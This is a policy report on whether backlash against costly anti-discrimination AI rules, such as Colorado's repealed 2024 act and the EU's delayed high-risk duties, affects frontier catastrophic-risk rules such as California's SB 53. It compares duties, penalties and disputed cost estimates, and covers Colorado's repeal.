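# Backlash against costly AI discrimination and high-risk rules, and its effect on catastrophic-risk rules

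## Two kinds of AI rule and the question of spillover

Since 2024, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written two kinds of rules for artificial intelligence. Harm-based rules deal with injuries that AI already causes to individuals, such as discrimination in hiring, lending or housing. Frontier rules deal with catastrophic risk, the chance that one of the most capable general models contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control over the model.

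Harm-based rules have suffered setbacks. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and repealed it in 2026, before it had applied to anyone. The European Union postponed its rules for hiring software and similar systems until the end of 2027. Complaints about cost were common in both cases. California's frontier law, the first in the country, took effect in January 2026. It remains unclear whether the reaction against harm-based rules extends to frontier rules.

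### An employer and a laboratory

Under Colorado's 2024 act, a Denver company that bought software to rank job applicants would have been a deployer, meaning a business that uses an AI system. The vendor would have been the developer, meaning the business that builds it. The software would have counted as a high-risk system, meaning one that a law singles out for heavier duties because of the decision or product it serves. Colorado's test, quoted in Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), was whether the system "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision" in employment, housing, lending, insurance and a few other fields. According to the National Law Review, employers would almost certainly have met this test, particularly in hiring.

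The company's central duty was to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination, meaning worse treatment by an automated system because of a protected trait. Because "reasonable care" is vague, the law would presume that the company had met the standard if it completed a list of tasks, unless someone proved otherwise. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, lists the tasks. The company had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment and review the software for discrimination every year. It had to tell applicants that software was a factor in the decision, let them correct wrong data, and let rejected applicants appeal to a human where technically feasible. It also had to publish a statement about the high-risk systems it used and report any discrimination it found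 to the attorney general within 90 days. The vendor had its own list, which consisted largely of documents the company would need for its impact assessment.

Harm-based rules do not always use the high-risk label. According to Brookings, New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools requires audits of the tools and notice to applicants, who may also request an alternative process. The label can also apply to risks other than discrimination. The EU's AI Act treats AI in employment as high-risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and applies the same label to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

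The laboratory falls under a different law, California's Senate Bill 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The law classes it as a large frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and if it and its affiliates took in over $500 million last year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer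 or user.

The laboratory must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models that it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. These requirements do not apply to the employer in Denver, and would not apply if the company moved to Los Angeles. The legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

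The two kinds of rule overlap somewhat, though, and firms that build advanced models can have their own objections to harm-based rules. A vendor can build a ranking tool on a frontier model, and laboratories hire people too. CFO Dive reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general to block the 2024 act and called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague.

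### From compliance cost to spillover

Compliance cost is the money, staff time and legal exposure that a rule imposes on those who must follow it. Companies start to bear it before a regulator gets involved. Even under Colorado's lighter replacement law, Proskauer advises employers to begin working out which tools the law covers and what notices, records and reviews those tools will need.

Backlash means organised opposition, provoked by a rule, that seeks to delay, narrow or repeal it. In Colorado it took the form of several years of negotiation, and of litigation. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that one side in the negotiations feared significant costs for companies with employees or customers in the state, and that many in the technology industry warned that firms would stay away. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily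 blocked enforcement in April 2026. These fights were largely over predicted costs, because the act's duties never came into force. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators conceded that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". However, they blamed late technical standards and late national preparations, so hostility towards the duties does not explain the whole European retreat.

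Spillover occurs when backlash against one kind of rule affects the prospects of another kind. The question here is whether backlash against costly harm-based rules makes frontier rules harder to pass and keep, makes them easier to pass and keep, or has no effect. "Harder" means harder than it would have been without the backlash, which nobody can observe. If a frontier bill fails after Colorado's repeal, the repeal did not necessarily cause the failure. A White House that dislikes state regulation in general could defeat both kinds of rule in the same month without either affecting the other.

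The pessimistic answer is crowding out, in which the backlash makes frontier rules less likely or weaker. Voters and legislators may not distinguish between kinds of AI law, so opponents can use stories of ruined small businesses in one state to argue against any AI bill in another. Coalitions that formed to fight a hiring law may stay together and fight other AI laws. Bundling, which means putting harm-based and frontier provisions into one legal instrument, adds to the danger because the two can then fall together. The EU bundled them when it regulated hiring software and general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks) in a single act. If crowding out is right, frontier bills should fail or be weakened most where the backlash was loudest, their opponents should cite the cost of harm-based rules, and governments that retreat on one kind of rule should tend to retreat on both.

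On the independence view, the two kinds of rule succeed or fail separately because they burden different people. The Denver employer has no reason to hire a lobbyist against SB 53, and the laboratory would dislike disclosing its safety practices whether or not Colorado had legislated. The success of frontier rules should then depend on separate causes, such as an AI accident, a governor's judgment or the laboratories' lobbying, and the timing of retreats from harm-based rules should not help predict it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, when Colorado's act was only months old. The reason Brookings quotes for the veto was the lack of empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, which seems to be an objection to the frontier bill itself rather than a reaction to harm-based rules.

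Clearing room is the optimistic hypothesis, in which the retreat of harm-based rules makes frontier rules easier to pass or keep. Legislatures have limited time, and businesses will accept only so much regulation. Once a broad, expensive bill has been dropped, a narrow one that binds a few rich companies looks cheap, and voting for it lets legislators show constituents that they are doing something about AI. If this hypothesis is right, frontier rules should pass soon after a harm-based retreat or as part of the same bargain, and business groups that fought the costlier bill should let the narrower one through. Sponsors should also advertise how few firms their bill affects, but this is weak evidence because a sensible sponsor would do so under any of the three hypotheses.

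### Delay, narrowing, repeal and preemption

News reports tend not to distinguish between the different ways rules can be weakened. A delay changes when a rule takes effect but not what it requires. For example, the act that Colorado's governor signed in August 2025 moved the start of the state's 2024 requirements from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Plural Policy, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). Delays still help opponents by giving them another legislative session to work with, and Colorado's opponents used that session.

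Narrowing a rule means keeping it but reducing what it requires or whom it covers. The EU's regulation amending the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, slightly narrows a duty on businesses. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The regulation also delays the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also expands the Act by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

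Repeal removes a rule, but legislatures often repeal and replace a rule in a single vote, and whether that counts as a repeal depends on what survived. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes a bill that "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) classes the result as a narrower law about transparency. Rejected applicants will still get an explanation and may ask for human review. But DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone. The change counts as a repeal because that duty was the 2024 act's core provision, meaning the part that did most to achieve its stated purpose, as distinct from its paperwork and outer scope.

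Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A state statute can then stay on the books without force, even if the legislature has not changed its mind. What a federal law displaces depends on its wording, which does not always follow the politics. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that would have displaced state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That category covers frontier rules more readily than duties on employers who merely use AI. Floor preemption is milder and displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, switched to floor preemption in November 2026 for her FRONTIER Act, a House bill on developers of the largest models, according to Broadband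 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Reading the appetite for frontier rules

Judging whether frontier rules have become easier or harder to pass and keep requires a measure of the appetite for them. Bills passed, provisions kept, enforcement and public support are all usable measures, but they can give different results.

Bill counts are easy to produce but also easy to misread. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) repeats a count by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, who found that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. These totals cover all AI bills, so they don't show how frontier rules in particular fared. Counts also miss dilution. Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, so SB 53's passage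 adds to the number of laws enacted even though it was a partial loss for anyone who wanted the earlier bill. Comparing which provisions survived from one bill to the next takes longer but is more informative.

Evidence from enforcement would be better still, because opponents can easily tolerate a law that nobody enforces, but there is little of it so far. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

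Public support is hard to attribute to one kind of rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, which found that more than half of voters gave AI and data centres heavy weight in choosing a candidate. A voter angry about a nearby data centre would have given the same answer as a voter afraid of engineered pandemics.

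In Utah, the measures of appetite for frontier rules diverged widely. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote a frontier bill, HB 286, which cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Counting bills passed would suggest that Utah had no appetite for frontier rules, but writing a frontier bill did not stop Fiefia from winning by a wide margin. Many other things affect a primary, however. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back, yet he also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith's *Panelists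 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). So people who prefer federal action do not always oppose frontier rules.

### Timeline, May 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Colorado's governor signs the act on high-risk AI systems | Colorado General Assembly |
| Later in 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Goodwin |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
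| 28 August 2025 | Colorado delays its act to 30 June 2026 | Plural Policy |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Goodwin |
| 19 November 2025 | European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | White & Case |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Goodwin |
| 12 February 2026 | White House opposes Utah's HB 286 | Broadband Breakfast |
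| 20 March 2026 | White House publishes a framework for a national AI standard | Broadband Breakfast |
| 27 April 2026 | Federal court temporarily blocks enforcement of Colorado's act | Scace |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado's governor signs the repeal and replacement | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| 4 June 2026 | House draft proposes three-year preemption | Roll Call |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
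| 27 July 2026 | EU amending regulation enters into force | White & Case |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes floor preemption | Broadband Breakfast |
| 2 December 2026 | New EU bans on AI-made sexual imagery begin to apply | European Union |

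## What each kind of rule costs, and who pays

Colorado's 2024 act, the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 all make companies assess risks and write down the results. The laws differ in how many companies must do this, how often they must repeat it, and how much they can lose by getting it wrong.

### The duties compared

Colorado put most of the recurring work on deployers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an employer would have had to complete an impact assessment of its hiring software every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records until three years after it stopped using the software. Each assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its risk of discriminating, its inputs and outputs, and how the employer monitored it. Only the vendor knows some of this, so the vendor's documents had to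 cover training data, known limitations and tests for bias.

Some clauses reduced the work. One assessment could cover a group of comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law counted if it was similar enough. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the assessments and the public statement. To qualify, it had to use the system as the vendor intended, not train the system on its own data, and give consumers access to the vendor's assessment. The act's other duties still applied.

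The EU puts the heaviest duties on providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. Providers must manage risks continuously, check that their training data are representative, and write technical documentation. They must also build in automatic logs and keep them for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. The European Commission's *Article 17* adds a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems* also lists a conformity assessment, in which the provider shows before the first sale that the system meets the requirements. Colorado did not require companies to show compliance before sale.

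SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer above the computing threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. The requirements for a risk framework and risk summaries apply only to developers that also exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. According to the statute's text in AGORA, these large developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers.

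| | Colorado's 2024 act | EU high-risk duties | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work | Deployers, such as employers | Providers, such as vendors of hiring software | Large frontier developers |
| Before use or release | Impact assessment, notices | Conformity assessment, documentation, registration | Report on each new model |
| Recurring work | Yearly assessment and review | Continuous risk management, logs | Yearly framework review, quarterly risk summaries |
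| Reports to authorities | Discrimination, within 90 days | Serious incidents | Critical incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The penalties are hard to compare because they are counted differently. Colorado's $20,000 figure comes from the Colorado General Assembly's fiscal note (2024). Legislative staff could not estimate the revenue from fines because they could not predict the number of cases. SB 53's figure is $1 million, but if a court in Colorado counted each applicant who received no notice as a separate violation, 500 applicants would expose an employer to $10 million in fines.

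The EU's percentage-based fines matter most for large companies. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024) lists the tiers of fines, and breaches of the high-risk duties fall in the 3 percent tier. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of a covered laboratory's revenue, about a fifteenth of the EU percentage.

Lawsuits can also add to companies' costs. Colorado's act did not let individuals sue under it. Only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, but the law lets employees who raise safety concerns sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

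### A formula and an invented example

A simple formula separates the parts of the bill:

Total cost = number of firms × (fixed cost + systems per firm × cost per system) + expected liability

The fixed cost covers work a company does once for all its systems, such as hiring a compliance officer. The cost per system covers the assessments and documents for each tool. Expected liability is the chance of a penalty or lawsuit multiplied by its likely size, summed across all firms.

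The following numbers are invented. Suppose a harm-based rule covers 10,000 deployers, each with three systems that cost $5,000 apiece to assess, and a frontier rule costs ten developers $1 million each. Suppose also that the rules create no fixed costs for deployers and no liability costs for anyone. The typical deployer has revenue of $5 million, and the typical developer has revenue of $5 billion.

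| Invented example | Harm-based rule | Frontier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that pay | 10,000 | 10 |
| Total cost | $150 million | $10 million |
| Cost per firm | $15,000 | $1 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.3% | 0.02% |

The harm-based rule costs 15 times as much in total, but the frontier rule costs about 67 times as much per firm. The harm-based rule also takes a larger share of a firm's revenue, though only because the example assumes small deployers. An employer with $100 million in revenue would pay 0.015 percent of it, a smaller share than the developer would pay. Each side can therefore cite an accurate figure that makes the rule it dislikes look more expensive.

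The total also depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. A fixed cost of $10,000 per deployer would raise the total for the harm-based rule from $150 million to $250 million. Exempting half the deployers would halve the total. Colorado's small-business exemption worked this way, excusing firms from the most expensive duties, while the clause on comparable systems reduced the number of assessments per firm.

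The formula leaves out costs that rise with the number of people affected. A retailer that rejects 20,000 applicants a year must send far more notices and hear far more appeals than an accounting firm that rejects 30, even if both use the same software. Colorado's replacement law keeps much of this cost. According to Ropes & Gray, it drops the risk programmes and impact assessments but keeps the human reviews and the explanations due within 30 days. The savings therefore go mainly to companies with many tools and few applicants.

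The formula also doesn't show who ends up paying. Vendors can add their costs to the price of the software, and employers can pass some of theirs on to customers. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* warns that counting only compliance costs misses these effects, along with any change in consumers' trust. Such a count also leaves out the harm to applicants rejected by biased software, which the rule is meant to prevent.

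### Many small payers

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. If a few firms bear the cost and the public shares the benefit, the firms have much stronger reasons to organise than members of the public do. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a law usually needs a politician or campaigner to rally public support. If the costs are spread thinly over many people or firms, each has little reason to fight the law.

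Frontier rules fit Wilson's entrepreneurial case well, because a handful of laboratories pay and everyone gets a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Taken literally, his account predicts that ten developers facing costs of $1 million each will resist harder than 10,000 employers facing $15,000 each. That seems right about how hard each company will fight, but it doesn't tell us how broad the opposition will become.

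Employers have advantages that Wilson's scattered payers lack. A small business will notice a cost of $15,000. Employers already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations, so they don't have to organise from scratch. Nearly every legislator represents some employers, but few have a frontier laboratory in their district. The harm-based rule therefore tends to produce wider opposition, even if the average opponent cares less than a laboratory would.

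Larger companies can also object to a rule by pointing to its costs for small businesses, which is more comfortable than complaining about their own paperwork. *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, a response to Colorado's act from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, lists a disproportionate impact on small and medium-sized businesses as its first concern.

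People who benefit from a harm-based rule are harder to organise. Many rejected applicants never learn that software was used in the decision, so they depend on civil-rights groups and unions to speak for them. In Wilson's classification, Colorado's act falls between the entrepreneurial case and the case in which costs and benefits are both diffuse. Its costs were spread over many firms, but those firms were much better organised than the applicants.

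### Where the European estimates came from

People arguing about the EU's AI Act repeatedly cite two figures, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small company and an overhead of 17 percent on AI spending. Both are based on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the European Commission. The researchers, who worked at the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, estimated the costs in late 2020, before the Commission had proposed the Act.

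The 17 percent figure applies to a high-risk system whose maker previously did none of what the law would require. A company that already tests its software for accuracy, for example, should pay less. Renda and colleagues also assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. If all AI systems cost about the same, the average overhead across them is then at most 1.7 percent.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, used the research to estimate much larger costs to European businesses, of €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. The centre was critical of the Act, and ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) introduced the estimate by calling the proposal the world's most restrictive regulation of AI.

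In *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), CEPS objected that the centre had misused its numbers. CEPS inferred that the centre had multiplied 17 percent by the highest forecast for all AI investment, whether high-risk or not. If so, applying the 10 percent assumption would cut €31 billion to about €3 billion, before any allowance for work that companies already do. CEPS also criticised the centre for treating whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for instance, the proposal covered only software that assesses students or decides who gets access.

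The €400,000 figure appears to combine the cost of setting up a new quality management system with a year's maintenance. CEPS had estimated that set-up would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintenance €71,400 a year. The highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400, and CEPS thought the centre had probably calculated its figure this way. A company that already had such a system would avoid most of this cost. So would an employer that only bought the software, because the requirement applies only to providers.

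How much the figure matters therefore depends on how many providers lack a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one, and that counting its cost would be "misleading". Ben Mueller, who wrote the centre's study, defended counting it. Both could be right about different companies, since a medical device manufacturer probably has such a system and a five-person start-up selling hiring software probably does not. According to Tech Monitor, a Commission official also rejected the €400,000 claim, saying that the centre had confused the official impact assessment with the supporting study.

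The figure reached the European Parliament anyway, in a paper by the German member Axel Voss (2022). The paper concluded that the cost would reduce profit by 40 percent at a company with €10 million in turnover and a 10 percent profit margin. The arithmetic is right for the first year, but after that, maintenance of €71,400 a year would take about 7 percent of the same profit. The example also assumes that the company sells a high-risk system and starts without any quality management, which is true of few small businesses.

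CEPS makes the stronger argument about the totals, although its own reputation was at stake and the Commission had paid for the research. It conceded that the set-up costs were significant for small companies and that reasonable researchers could reach higher or lower figures. The estimates are based on the 2021 proposal, which legislators later changed.

Researchers have nonetheless kept citing the numbers since the dispute. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) both give €400,000 and 17 percent as upper estimates of the Act's cost. Marino and Lane took the 17 percent from a work led by Moritz Laurer, an author of the original study. Neither paper mentions in its discussion of costs that the higher figure assumes a company without a quality management system.

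Some of the cost of the European rules came from uncertainty about how to comply. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimated that implementing a single technical standard takes six to twelve months. Standards bodies planned about 35 standards for the AI Act and expected to finish most of them only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026, a few months before the original deadline of August 2026. The article called for fewer standards and at least another year. Even if a company's duties stay the same, extra time lets it avoid paying for rushed work or for procedures that the final standard makes useless.

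The Commission's Omnibus proposal aimed to reduce other compliance costs. According to a summary by the Council of the EU, it would permit the processing of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Without that permission, a vendor may have to test for racial discrimination without knowing anyone's race. The proposal would also give companies more access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out a system under a regulator's supervision. Both measures should lower the cost per system without changing the number of firms covered.

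### The $600 billion claim

American opponents of state AI laws cite a much larger figure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, has estimated that federal preemption of these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects to come from faster adoption of AI.

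Roughly 94 percent of the claimed savings depends on predictions that state laws will slow adoption substantially, that preemption will reverse the slowdown, and that the resulting adoption will raise productivity and taxable income. CCIA supplied its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The result also measures money for the Treasury, so it cannot be compared with an employer's compliance costs or the European estimates.

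Even if the figure were right, it would be weak evidence about frontier rules. It covers state AI laws as a group, and a law that slows a hospital's purchase of diagnostic software affects adoption very differently from one that makes an AI lab publish a risk framework. Anyone arguing for preempting SB 53 would need an estimate of what SB 53 itself costs.

### Are frontier rules cheap?

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, estimated what the European Parliament's draft duties would cost developers of general-purpose models. For models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, the estimate was 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment needed to build the model, including chips, other hardware and engineers. For a model that costs $1 billion to build, this would be $700,000 to $13.4 million.

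The memo gives a useful order of magnitude but is weak evidence about SB 53. It covered a draft of a different law, and its models were at or below the size at which SB 53 starts to apply. If the compliance work costs about the same for a larger model, the percentage should fall as models grow. The memo was also an advocacy document, which recommended stricter requirements than the negotiators were then considering and argued that these would not hinder innovation.

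The text of SB 53 gives further reasons to expect a low cost. The legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can put the required information in its system card, the document that laboratories commonly publish with a new model. A laboratory that already does the work pays mainly for the differences between its practice and the law, while one with no framework pays the full cost of compliance. CEPS adjusted for existing practice in Europe in the same way.

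However, turning a voluntary framework into a legal duty adds legal costs and may weaken the framework. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so each promise becomes a possible violation. Lawyers will want to review the document and may advise the company to promise less.

SB 53 is also cheap because legislators removed more expensive provisions. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, which could cost a laboratory far more than the paperwork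 if it delayed a release.

Audits and daily penalties would raise developers' costs considerably. Suppose that each of the ten developers in the invented example also has to buy a yearly outside audit for $2 million, under a requirement like the one Illinois has adopted. Each developer's cost triples to $3 million and their total rises to $30 million, which is still only a fifth of what the deployers pay.

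Suppose each of the ten developers has a one in ten chance of filing a required report 90 days late. If the penalty is a single $1 million for a late report, their combined expected liability is $1 million. If the penalty is $1 million for each day, their expected liability is $90 million, which brings the total cost of the frontier rule to $120 million, close to the $150 million cost of the harm-based rule. Developers can avoid most of the increase by filing on time, but they will count the risk when deciding whether to oppose the bill. The whole $120 million would still fall on ten companies, and the 10,000 employers would have no costs to object to.

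## How cost complaints undid Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislature spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the 2024 act before replacing it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Businesses complained about compliance costs throughout, but some of the most influential objections had little to do with cost.

### The governor's reservations

Legislators introduced the act, SB 24-205, on 10 April 2024 and passed it within a month. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports votes of 28–7 in the Senate and 41–22 in the House, where about six Democrats joined most Republicans in opposition. Some of the pressure to change the bill came from outside business. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* lists lobbyists for the ACLU of Colorado and a teachers' union, AFT Colorado, as seeking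 amendments.

The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups urged Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He signed it on 17 May but attached a letter criticising it. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, an attack on the act by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the letter at length. Polis complained that the act would "create a complex compliance regime" with "significant, affirmative reporting requirements". He also objected to "regulating the results of AI systems use, regardless of intent", because in his view discrimination law usually targets intentional conduct. This second objection would apply even if compliance were free, since it concerns what should count as discrimination. Polis also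 asked Congress to preempt state rules of this kind, including Colorado's.

Before the bill passed, a group of small AI developers warned in a letter quoted by R Street of "untenable burdens on Colorado's businesses, particularly startups". Neither the quoted passage nor R Street gives a figure for the burden. As an example, R Street said small AI providers would struggle with mandatory impact assessments, but the act required these from deployers and excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees. Small developers had a better complaint about the documents they had to give their customers, because the small-business exemption covered only deployers.

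### Two failed rewrites

A state task force reported in February 2025, but its members largely could not agree on what to change. On 28 April, nine days before the session ended, the act's original champion, Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced a rewrite with Representative Brianna Titone. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the bill, SB 318, which would have removed the duty of care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It would have postponed most of the act to January 2027 and exempted more small businesses, as well as developers that publish their models' weights and make basic disclosures. It would also have required deployers to disclose more about their systems and offer applicants a more detailed right of appeal.

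Consumer and civil rights groups were unhappy with the bill but did not reject it outright. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Colorado Sun that the rewrite met almost all of industry's demands but few of those made by public interest groups. He still thought the law's foundation was strong and that "this might be the best we can get right now". He attributed the groups' weak position partly to the technology industry's confidence in its power in Washington.

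SB 318 failed anyway, and Polis called a special session for August. Similar criticism stalled every bill there too, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Days before the session closed, Rodriguez proposed delaying the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026, the only change the legislature could agree on. Attorney General Phil Weiser, also a Democrat, would have to enforce the act, but he said that month that it was "really problematic" and needed fixing. xAI (2026) later quoted him in its complaint against the state.

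### A draft, a lawsuit and a repeal

In autumn 2025 Polis assembled a work group of technology companies, other businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. Hospitals and schools could be deployers themselves, for example if they used software to decide who receives care or a school place. On 17 March the group released its proposal, Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), written as a bill to repeal and reenact the 2024 provisions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the proposal replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices to consumers. The governor's office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it, although Consumer Finance Monitor reports that even the group's members thought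 it needed more work.

xAI sued on 9 April, before anyone had introduced the proposal in the legislature. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describe four constitutional claims. xAI argued that the act compelled and restricted speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague and denied people equal protection of the laws. The speech claim concerned xAI's chatbot, Grok. As Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* explains, xAI said that it would have to change Grok's training and answers to suit the state's opinions on contested subjects.

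On 24 April the federal government moved to join the case on xAI's side, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection because a company obliged to prevent unintentional differences between groups would have to adjust its software's results by race or sex, and that this is itself discrimination. It also objected that the act exempted software used to increase diversity. The department's announcement attacked "woke DEI ideology", though one official also mentioned barriers to innovation. The department's underlying objection was close to the one Polis had made in 2024, that the act covered unintentional discrimination.

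No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the act, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that the judge was approving a pause the parties had jointly requested. They wanted it partly because the legislature seemed likely to replace the act. The order does not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

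Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly records that it passed the Senate 34–1 on 7 May and the House 57–6 on 9 May, far wider margins than in 2024. Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez called the old act "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Coleman recalled applying for a job as Rashad and hearing nothing, then getting the job when he applied as James two weeks later.

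### What the replacement removed and kept

The replacement regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The comparison below draws on Arnold & Porter, Davis Wright Tremaine, McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) and Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

| Provision of the 2024 act | In the replacement law |
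|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Removed; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Removed |
| Impact assessments and yearly reviews | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Removed |
| Telling people whenever they interact with AI | Removed as a general duty |
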